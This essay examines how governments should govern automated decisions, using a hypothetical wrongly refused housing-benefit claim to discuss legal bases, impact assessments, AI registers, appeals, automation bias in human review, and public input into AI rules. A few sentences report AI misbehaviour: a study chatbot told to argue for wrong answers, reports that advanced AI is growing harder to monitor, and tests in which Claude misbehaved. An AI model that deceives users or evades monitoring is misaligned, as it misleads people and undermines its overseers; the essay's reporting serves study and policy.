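Suppose Rosa earns €1,500 a month and applies for €300 a month in housing benefit. Households with an income below €2,400 qualify. The housing office's software looks up her address in the population register, which still lists the previous tenant, who moved out without reporting it. The software adds that tenant's income of €1,300 to Rosa's, gets €2,800 and refuses the claim.

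No real office has to follow all four sets of rules, but together they show where somebody could have caught the mistake.

**Legal basis.** The benefits law counts the income of people who live together as a household, but the software counts the income of everyone registered at an address, a rule that no legislator adopted. Canada's Directive requires officials to consult their lawyers from the concept stage of a project. A lawyer who compared the code with the law could have found the mismatch before Rosa applied, though Robodebt showed that officials can ignore or hide legal advice.

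The law must also allow a computer to decide. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 explicitly allows this for many benefits, provided that an official is responsible for operating the computer. Without such a provision, even a favourable decision may have no legal force. In 2018 an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter that appeared to let a taxpayer off part of a debt was not a decision, because no official had made up their mind.

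**The choice not to automate.** Under M-25-21, US agencies must compare the expected benefits of high-impact AI with their existing methods, and stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risks. Canada's impact assessment includes a question about why a department wants to automate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed defining some uses as unacceptable, such as police action based only on a prediction that somebody will commit a crime.

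A caseworker could have phoned Rosa and settled the matter in ten minutes. The office could still automate claims in which the register and the applicant agree, since there is little to ask about, and leave the mismatches to its staff. This would cost more than automating everything but would avoid most errors of this kind.

**Impact assessment.** Public authorities will have to assess how high-risk AI affects people's fundamental rights before they use it, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. Canada already requires a scored assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and a system's percentage score places it at one of four levels. Systems that score above 50 per cent fall into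 Levels III and IV, where the Directive's 2023 text requires a person to make the final decision.

Suppose Rosa's housing office scores 95 points for risk, or 56 per cent. If it also earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions, the tool takes 15 per cent off the risk score:

95 × 0.85 ≈ 81 points, or 48 per cent of 169

The system drops to Level II, where it may refuse claims without direct human involvement. Good precautions might justify that, but the office fills in the form itself. The instructions also tell officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

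A useful assessment would identify whose register entries are wrong. People who move often are likely to have more address errors, and many of them are poor. To find out whether errors also affect ethnic minorities more, the office might need data on ethnicity, which European law normally restricts. The EU's 2026 amendment lets users of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

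Before a government office signs a contract for a company's software, it needs to secure the right to inspect that software. Canada's Directive requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it. Under M-25-21, agencies without access to a system's code or data must test it another way, for example by sending it questions or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. The second method relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

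American policy is firmer about the political slant of language models. Since March 2026, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has required agencies' procurement policies to ensure that contracts for these models address the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles". But a politically neutral model could still wrongly count the previous tenant as part of Rosa's household. Her office's contract should also require the vendor to announce every update and to hand over the records if the office changes supplier.

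### Do the public registers list what governments use?

A public register lets journalists, charities and legislators see that a system exists before it is used to refuse anyone. Public authorities in the EU will have to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. A supplier can argue that its product is not high-risk despite its listed purpose. It must still register the product, though the 2026 amendment reduced the information it has to give, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

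Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal institutions. Some of the others may use no AI, but a register can't show which ones failed to report. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government assembled this early version partly from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, so it was learning about some of its own systems from outsiders' questions.

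About 86 per cent of the listed systems were for internal use, but a tool that only officials see can still affect the public. One such tool helps officers assess employers' applications to hire foreign workers by highlighting "essential details", and an applicant might never learn which details it left out. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Das and colleagues also found that the entries rarely explained how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes. An entry for Rosa's office might accurately describe the software as a tool that "verifies household income", but that description would not help anyone find the error.

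Canadian departments also have to publish their impact assessments online, but the law professor Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some are available. The government consulted the public on a better version of the register in early 2026.

The American inventory is much larger, with 3,611 uses across 56 agencies for 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop found that agencies differ widely in what they disclose as high-impact, so the department's high count may reflect more careful reporting rather than greater risk.

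Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's precautions to high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed systems and stopped using four others. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the change may well have been correct. The State Department's inventory contained no information about an appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses.

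Several of the departments with the most power over individuals were behind. When FedScoop checked, neither the Justice Department nor Homeland Security, whose agents use a phone app to identify people by their faces, had posted an update. Earlier, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses of AI had a finished impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The Justice Department also said it had withheld some information from its inventory.

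Britain had published less. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted 33 published records in January 2025, nearly a year after the government made the standard compulsory for its departments.

None of these counts shows what share of the systems in use is missing, because nobody has an independent list of them. An auditor could estimate the share by picking software contracts at random and checking whether each system appears in the register. The same check would show whether a department had described a benefits system as an office tool.

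### When the refusal arrives

Registers help people who know to look for them, but Rosa needs the office to tell her that software will assess her claim. Canada's Directive requires departments to give notice in plain language, through every channel they use, for all but the lowest-impact systems. From December 2027, public bodies in the EU will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

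The best time for this notice is while Rosa is filling in the form. If the form showed her the second adult listed at her address, she could say that he had left, and the office would not make the wrong decision. A sentence about "automated processing" at the bottom of the page would meet a weak notice rule without helping her.

If the office refuses, it owes her reasons. For higher-impact systems, Canada's Directive requires a meaningful explanation with any refusal of a benefit. The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Rosa knows what she earns, so "Your household income is above the limit" would only puzzle her. She would learn what went wrong and what evidence to send if the office wrote, "We counted €1,300 earned by a second adult because the population register lists him at your address."

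Rosa then needs an appeal that can help her before she loses her flat. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", without placing unnecessary burdens on the person. If her rent is due in three weeks and appeals take six months, the office should pay her provisionally while it decides. The reviewer also has to check evidence beyond the population register, because the register will still list the second adult.

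Citron recommends that automated systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that officials who hear appeals explain how far they relied on the computer. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how American agencies should determine which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. If Rosa's office deletes these materials after 30 days, nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened to her.

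The register probably lists former tenants at other applicants' addresses too, and a successful appeal would correct only one case, as with Robodebt. Canada's 2024 review proposed that departments record complaints and each time staff override a system, and use these records to correct it. In Rosa's case, the office should then search for every other refusal that depended on a second adult the applicant had not mentioned.

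Rosa's rights depend on where she lives. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so an American claimant could not sue an agency just for skipping its impact assessment. Canada's Directive is also government policy, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to departments that ignore it. Claimants in both countries can still rely on older law on fair procedure. The AI Act will bind public bodies directly, which is an advantage of passing a statute, even if doing so takes years.

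### Who switches it off?

Appeals reveal only the errors that people contest, and someone who trusts the office or can't face the paperwork may accept the refusal. The office therefore has to look for mistakes itself. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims a month and 3 per cent of those refusals are wrong. If caseworkers recheck 100 refusals at random, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that they will find no errors. They must contact the applicants and check each claim from scratch, because the data the software used caused its errors.

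M-25-21 requires agencies to keep monitoring high-impact systems and to discontinue any that don't comply. But a department's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must publish a summary of the waiver. Few agencies had used waivers by April 2026. The memorandum also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices but sets no numerical limit on either, so an agency could keep a large "pilot" running for years unless somebody challenged the label.

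In the EU, public bodies will have to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a rule is easier to follow if the office has decided beforehand when to suspend a system. Rosa's office could name one official who must suspend automatic refusals if more than 1 per cent of rechecked cases turn out to be wrong. That official's budget should not depend on the savings. The office could also keep enough caseworkers to take over the next morning.

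### From a parking fine to a national budget

Rosa's case involves a clear income limit, a factual mistake and a loss that can quickly become serious. Other decisions differ on these points, so the same software might be acceptable for one decision but not another.

A town can let software issue parking fines because councillors set the amount and the grounds for cancelling a fine, a camera records how long each car stayed, and the town can refund a mistake in full. Drivers should still be able to reach a person, because the grounds may not cover a breakdown or a medical emergency. The town also has to monitor the total, since a small error repeated 10,000 times takes a lot of money from people, most of whom will pay rather than argue.

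An office should delegate less to software when deciding whether to **refuse housing benefit**. Software can collect the documents, approve straightforward claims and flag discrepancies. It could also refuse a claim if the applicant's own payslips show an income above the limit, as long as the letter gives that reason and a person will review the refusal on request. But deciding whether two people form a household takes judgement, and the answer may determine whether somebody keeps their home. A caseworker should contact the applicant and make that decision, whatever the register shows. The caseworker may still just approve what the software suggests, which is a separate problem.

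A judge should decide any **prison sentence**, because the state can pay compensation for a year wrongly spent in prison but can't give the year back. The judge also has to decide what this person deserves for this act and explain it to them, which takes more than predicting what they will do next. Software could find similar cases, or warn a judge that a proposed sentence is much harsher than usual. The AI Act classes tools that help judges apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble says that the final decision must remain a human one. A legislature that wanted to let software decide sentences should have to say so explicitly. In the United States, the major questions doctrine would probably require similarly clear authorization from Congress before an agency could do this.

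A **national budget** can't be delegated to software in the same way, because no earlier decision sets the software's aims. A country sets its aims by choosing between hospitals, tax cuts and warships, and that choice belongs to an authorized body. The American Constitution lets the government spend money only under a law that Congress has passed. Legislators can still delegate some of the arithmetic, as they do when a formula raises pensions in line with prices. AI could also estimate what each proposal would cost or draft several complete budgets. Legislators would then need time to compare the drafts, staff who could check the figures without using the same AI, and the power to amend any line.

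## Does human oversight keep the decision human?

Human oversight means that a person can check, change or stop a system's decisions. Suppose Rosa's housing office lets its software recommend refusals but requires a caseworker to approve each one. If the caseworker approves every recommendation without opening the file, the software is making the decisions, even though they are formally the caseworker's. Rosa gets the same refusal she would have gotten without the caseworker. Whether oversight keeps the decision human depends on what the person does with each case, and you can't tell that from the office's rules.

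To review Rosa's refusal properly, the caseworker needs enough time to read the file and information the software didn't use, such as payslips or a phone call to Rosa. She has to be competent enough to know that the law counts households, not addresses. She also needs the authority to change the result, and she must not be penalized for using it. If her manager judges her by how many cases she closes, or requires a page of reasons when she disagrees with the software but none when she agrees, she will soon learn to agree. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London local government's technology office, likewise calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent.

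Real offices don't always provide these things. The Dutch officials who examined high-scoring childcare applications, for example, didn't know why the model had picked those applications.

### How the law tells advice from a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the law firm TLT, the exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that the law allows. Read literally, the word "solely" also lets an organisation avoid the article by having someone approve each automated decision without reviewing it.

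In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. The case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and that a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

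The judges also worried about a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank had been the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman that information, and the bank could not have given it to her because it didn't have the formula. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

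The judgment matters to governments because many buy scores from companies. If a benefits office stops payments to almost everyone a supplier's software rates as a likely fraudster, the supplier may be making decisions about claimants, even if an official signs each letter. A court would have to look at how officials use the score, because the contract may call it advice.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

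An inspector can easily confirm that software has a stop button, but it is harder to confirm that a tired official would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) therefore describes effective oversight as difficult to assess with traditional compliance tests. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features: nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and people can lose their liberty over a wrong match in those fields.

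Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make most significant decisions about people without any human involvement. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

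The UK government considered the old data protection rules too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles to innovation, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in evidence to Parliament that the change would take away people's right to meaningful human involvement in most significant decisions. The change matters less for many benefit claims, which the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed computers to decide, than for decisions where no such law existed.

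A token click is not enough under the new Act, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". But the Act does not define "meaningful", and it lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which arrangements count. The test for the intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence the result, so the test would be met even if the official never took that opportunity.

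### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

Laws that require human oversight assume that a person with the power to correct software will use that power well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, tested that assumption against the research. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. None required an agency to check beforehand whether people could oversee the system.

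Green found little support for the idea that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Automation bias can make an official miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations of the software's recommendations, another popular remedy, can make people trust them more even when they are wrong. In London, police who checked matches from live facial recognition judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

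People who overrule software often choose the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, so they did not feel bound by them. But Green cites several American studies in which judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

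The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on when people follow algorithmic advice. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. Reviewers with that bias would be more likely to let through the software's mistakes about minorities than its mistakes about other people.

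The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not defer to algorithms more than to a human expert, though the comparison does not show whether they relied too much on both. They also did not show the ethnic bias. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

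### Reviewing a language model

Much of this research used software that produced a score or a simple prediction. A language model produces fluent answers and can generate arguments for them, which might help or mislead a reviewer.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities, who help people apply for food benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance to control what share were right, from 53 to 100 per cent.

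| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbots helped, and even the poor ones did so on average. But the caseworkers did not reliably catch the chatbots' mistakes. On the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers who could have answered correctly by themselves gave wrong answers because of the chatbot.

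Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those with a chatbot that was always right scored 65 per cent, when they could have scored 100 by copying its answers. This is not enough reason to remove the caseworkers, even for a government that cares only about accuracy, because the researchers had asked them not to use search engines or other tools during the test. A caseworker with a policy manual and time to consult it might catch more errors and reject less good advice.

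*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the basic experiment, psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four.

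Students who found out the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell helpful chatbots from unhelpful ones. They followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67 per cent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, students followed the helpful chatbot 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent. Even with feedback, 61 per cent of students in the first experiment whose chatbot had just been wrong four times in a row still accepted its answer to a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about.

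The chatbot in that experiment ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and unlike a benefits office's software, it was instructed to persuade people. The finding about feedback is still worrying for such an office, because a caseworker who wrongly approves the refusal of Rosa's claim will normally hear nothing more about it. If Rosa appeals, the result may arrive months later and go to somebody else.

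A chatbot's tone can also affect how well people oversee it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested different styles on community health workers, who accepted 90 per cent of the wrong advice from a friendly chatbot, significantly more than from a neutral one. A supplier that makes its software pleasant to use could therefore unintentionally make it harder to oversee.

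But Green's conclusion is too sweeping for some cases, including one he cites. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-protection tool show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. In the Colorado trial, children did better when social workers could see a risk score, although the teams did not simply follow it.

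In both places, staff had information about the family to compare with the score. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules, and the students had only their own reasoning. People seem better at spotting a machine's mistakes when they have independent evidence. A payslip would probably help Rosa's caseworker more than a detailed explanation of the software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research showing that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on software, and that having to answer to other people reduces automation bias.

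### Two hundred refusals a day

A small calculation shows what time pressure could do. All the figures are illustrative and do not come from a real office. Suppose software recommends 200 refusals a day to one reviewer, who works seven and a half hours. That leaves 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each case. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the refusals, or 10 a day, are wrong. The reviewer overrules 30 per cent of the wrong refusals but also, by mistake, 2 per cent of the 190 correct ones:

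wrong refusals that get through = 10 × 0.70 = 7

correct refusals overturned = 190 × 0.02 = 3.8

total wrong decisions = 7 + 3.8 = 10.8

The software alone would have made 10 wrong decisions, so the review slightly increases the number of errors. The review may still be worth having, because a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong payment. But over 220 working days, the reviewer would still approve 1,540 wrong refusals.

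Now suppose that reviewers have payslips and enough time to read them. They catch 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and overturn only 0.5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Per 200 recommended refusals | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that get through | 7 | 2 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 3.8 | about 1 |
| Total wrong decisions | 10.8 | about 3 |
| Share of recommendations overruled | 3.4% | 4.5% |

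An auditor who looked only at how often reviewers overruled the software would see little difference between them. Yet some of the European guidance in Green's survey treats frequent agreement as a sign that the software is really making the decision. That test would catch an official who approves everything, but it would miss the hurried reviewer, who overrules nearly seven cases a day, more than half of them wrongly. It could also penalise a good reviewer of accurate software, since in this example a reviewer who made no mistakes would agree with 95 per cent of the recommendations. The office needs to know how often its reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong.

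Carefully reviewing 200 refusals at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, a day's work for almost seven people. An office that bought the software to save on staff has a strong incentive to accept hurried reviews instead.

### When oversight protects a bad system

Green argues that weak human review can do harm by helping officials justify systems they should not be using. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. Courts have no reason to use scores that must not change any sentence. If the scores may change some sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough, and a judge's freedom to ignore them doesn't show that they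 are.

Oversight can also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. The officers had investigated badly, but disciplining them would not address the department leaders' decision to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

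Making a named official accountable for each decision is better than having no one accountable, if the official had a fair chance to get the decision right. An official who had two minutes and the same faulty register as the software did not have that chance, so the forum that examines the error should question the managers who set the workload. Even excellent review has limits, as Green points out, because an official who corrects every false match does nothing for people who object to the police scanning their faces at all.

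### What would make review work?

An office could change what reviewers see and when they see it. Green thinks it is promising to have people make a preliminary decision before the software shows its own. Rosa's caseworker would look at the payslips, work out the household's income and only then see the recommendation. If it conflicted with her own result, she would know there was something to investigate. The software could also present the relevant evidence without recommending anything, though what it left out would still influence her.

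Green doubts that better design can solve the whole problem. Agencies often adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check its work, which can be harder than doing the original task. British testers reported in December 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

Random audits, which the office needs anyway, could give reviewers the feedback they lack if auditors promptly told them which refusals they had wrongly approved. The office could also add test cases with known errors to the reviewers' files and measure how many they catch. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that prompt feedback would help, though nobody has shown that it works as well for caseworkers over months of routine files. The people who run the system should also see the results. If managers used the results only to punish reviewers, reviewers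 might overrule correct decisions to look vigilant.

A second reviewer would help less than it might seem. If two hurried reviewers in the illustrative office worked independently and either could overturn a refusal, the wrong refusals that get through would fall from 7 to 4.9 a day, but the correct refusals overturned would almost double, to 7.5. If the second reviewer could see that a colleague had already approved the refusal, or if both relied on the same register, more than 4.9 wrong refusals a day would get through. Sending disagreements to a third person with time to contact the applicant would be better.

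Green would require agencies to justify using the software at all, and then to prove that human oversight works before relying on it. He would ban some uses however accurate the software was. He would leave decisions entirely to people if they required a lot of discretion and the software was untrustworthy. For a simple rule and a well-tested system, he would let the software make most or all of the decisions, since too much human involvement might make them worse.

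If people and software were to work together, researchers would test the arrangement first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. The agency could go ahead only if the tests suggested that the arrangement would improve decisions and that people could do the oversight expected of them. It would then have to keep monitoring how staff used the system.

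Small councils could struggle to pay for such tests. Gosciak and colleagues show that the tests are feasible, but their study needed expert-checked questions and more caseworkers than many councils employ. Councils that use the same software could share the cost, as long as each checked the results under its own workload. Councils would still need audits after a good result, because people may be more careful during a short experiment than in their everyday work.

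The burden of proof should still fall on Rosa's office. If it cannot show that its reviewers catch wrong refusals, it should not count their approval as a safeguard. It could give them more time and better evidence, or stop using the software in those cases. Under Green's proposal, it would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology. City departments may use it only after the elected council has discussed it at a public meeting and approved it.

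## Who should have the say, and how?

Cambridge's rule makes control of surveillance technology democratic because the council decides on each purchase, and residents can argue with councillors beforehand and vote them out afterwards. If the police chief alone approved purchases, a public official would still be governing the technology, but residents would have no part in the decision.

A city government knows who its residents are, but it is much less clear who the public is when a company builds a model in one country and sells it worldwide.

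### Everyone affected, or everyone bound?

Political theorists have two standard answers to who should have a say. One is everyone a decision affects, which is the standard Erman and Furendal use for AI. The other is everyone who has to obey the rules.

Suppose the call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to a model from San Francisco never uses it herself. A teacher in Nairobi plans lessons with the model and has to follow the company's terms of use. If only those bound by the rules have a say, the teacher should help decide the terms, but the worker gets no say even though she has lost more.

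Giving a say to everyone affected by a decision about AI would include a call-centre worker who could lose her job to it, but this standard is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. If a legislature banned companies from replacing call-centre staff with AI, she would keep her job and customers elsewhere might pay more. Nobody could list the voters without knowing the outcome, and a list of everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome would include most of the world.

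Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, suggest a more practical test. They see a stronger moral case for sharing power over a decision when it harms or benefits outsiders, when those people can't reasonably avoid its effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of involving them. The safety standard for releasing a model passes this test because a cyberattack could hit people who have never used the model, while the tone of a chatbot's jokes fails because a user who dislikes it can switch to another chatbot.

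A company could reasonably ask its users about the jokes. A much wider public should have a say in the safety standard, including the worker in Manila. Her government can regulate models sold in the Philippines and negotiate with other governments about the rest. That gives her an indirect say, though a weak one if her government has little to bargain with.

### How much power does the public get?

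Democratic input consists of public views that a decision-maker invites and may ignore, while democratic control is the public's power, direct or through representatives, to set the agenda and bind the decision-maker. Ovadya and colleagues describe the range between them with six Democracy Levels, inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. A higher level means that a company or agency has handed over more of its power.

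Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and Meta has held several online forums on AI. Ovadya and colleagues place both at Level 1.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | A company writes its chatbot's rules itself |
| 1 | Gives advice on a question the authority chose | Anthropic's experiment; Meta's forums |
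| 2 | Writes a decision that stands unless the authority vetoes it under rules set beforehand | A public panel writes rules that a company can reject only on listed grounds |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision when the authority asks for one | A council calls a binding referendum on a data centre |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition is met | Residents force a binding vote by collecting enough signatures |
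| 5 | Also controls when and how such decisions happen | A constitution that citizens can amend |

The levels measure how much power has moved, not how well people use it. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta has committed to following those rulings, but only Level 1 when it advises on wider policy. The board was not designed to represent Meta's users, even when its rulings are binding. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. They warn that binding a company to the result of a poor process can be risky.

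### What Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did with the answers

The Anthropic experiment used Constitutional AI, the method of training a model on written principles. Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The organisers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have improved the answers, but it excluded people whom AI could affect even if they knew little about it.

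Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and ideas that training on principles could not deliver, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement:

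score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95 per cent of group A agrees with a statement, but only 40 per cent of group B does, and group B is half the size of group A. About three-quarters of all participants support the statement, yet it scores only 0.38. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers kept statements that scored about 0.72 or higher.

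*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this, but it protects only minorities that the software can identify from their votes. A small group with an unusual need, spread across both clusters, could still lose every time.

About half the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each set and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether it followed those principles.

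According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company added one principle when it trained Claude 3, which it announced in March 2024. The principle instructs the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the new constitution it published in January 2026, but its announcement does not mention a public vote.

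Anthropic has kept consulting people in other ways. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how an AI interviewer talked to tens of thousands of Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Anthropic has also met scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One meeting led to an experiment, reported in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. With this option, Claude misbehaved markedly less in several tests. Such conversations may improve a model more than a survey would, but Anthropic chooses whom to invite and what to do with their ideas.

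Meta's forums use deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the subject in small groups and then answers again. Its October 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). A year later, participants in a forum on AI agents supported agents that remember earlier conversations and respond to emotional cues, and they consistently favoured transparency and user controls, as the lab reports in *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

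Meta had commercial reasons to build agents like that anyway, so it is hard to tell what the forum changed. Meta says only that the findings "inform product and policy decisions", though it has promised to disclose more about how it uses them. Meanwhile, its staff wrote the rules that mattered most. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines, approved by its legal, policy and engineering staff, had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after reporters asked about them.

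OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). According to VentureBeat, the teams found that opinions could change from day to day and that it was hard to reach people across digital and cultural divides. When the programme ended, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work (Reuters, *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software*, 2024).

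In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out its intentions for the models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants largely agreed with the document and that the company made some changes where they disagreed. This is more than Meta has shown, but it is still Level 1 because OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

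Claudia Chwalisz, who leads DemocracyNext, asked in a speech whether consultations can ever be real oversight when the companies they are meant to govern commission them. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* quotes her as asking whether they might instead be "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". The people who ran these experiments may have been sincere, but they mainly asked how a chatbot should behave, and the companies kept the decision about whether to train a more powerful one.

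### Assemblies that governments convene

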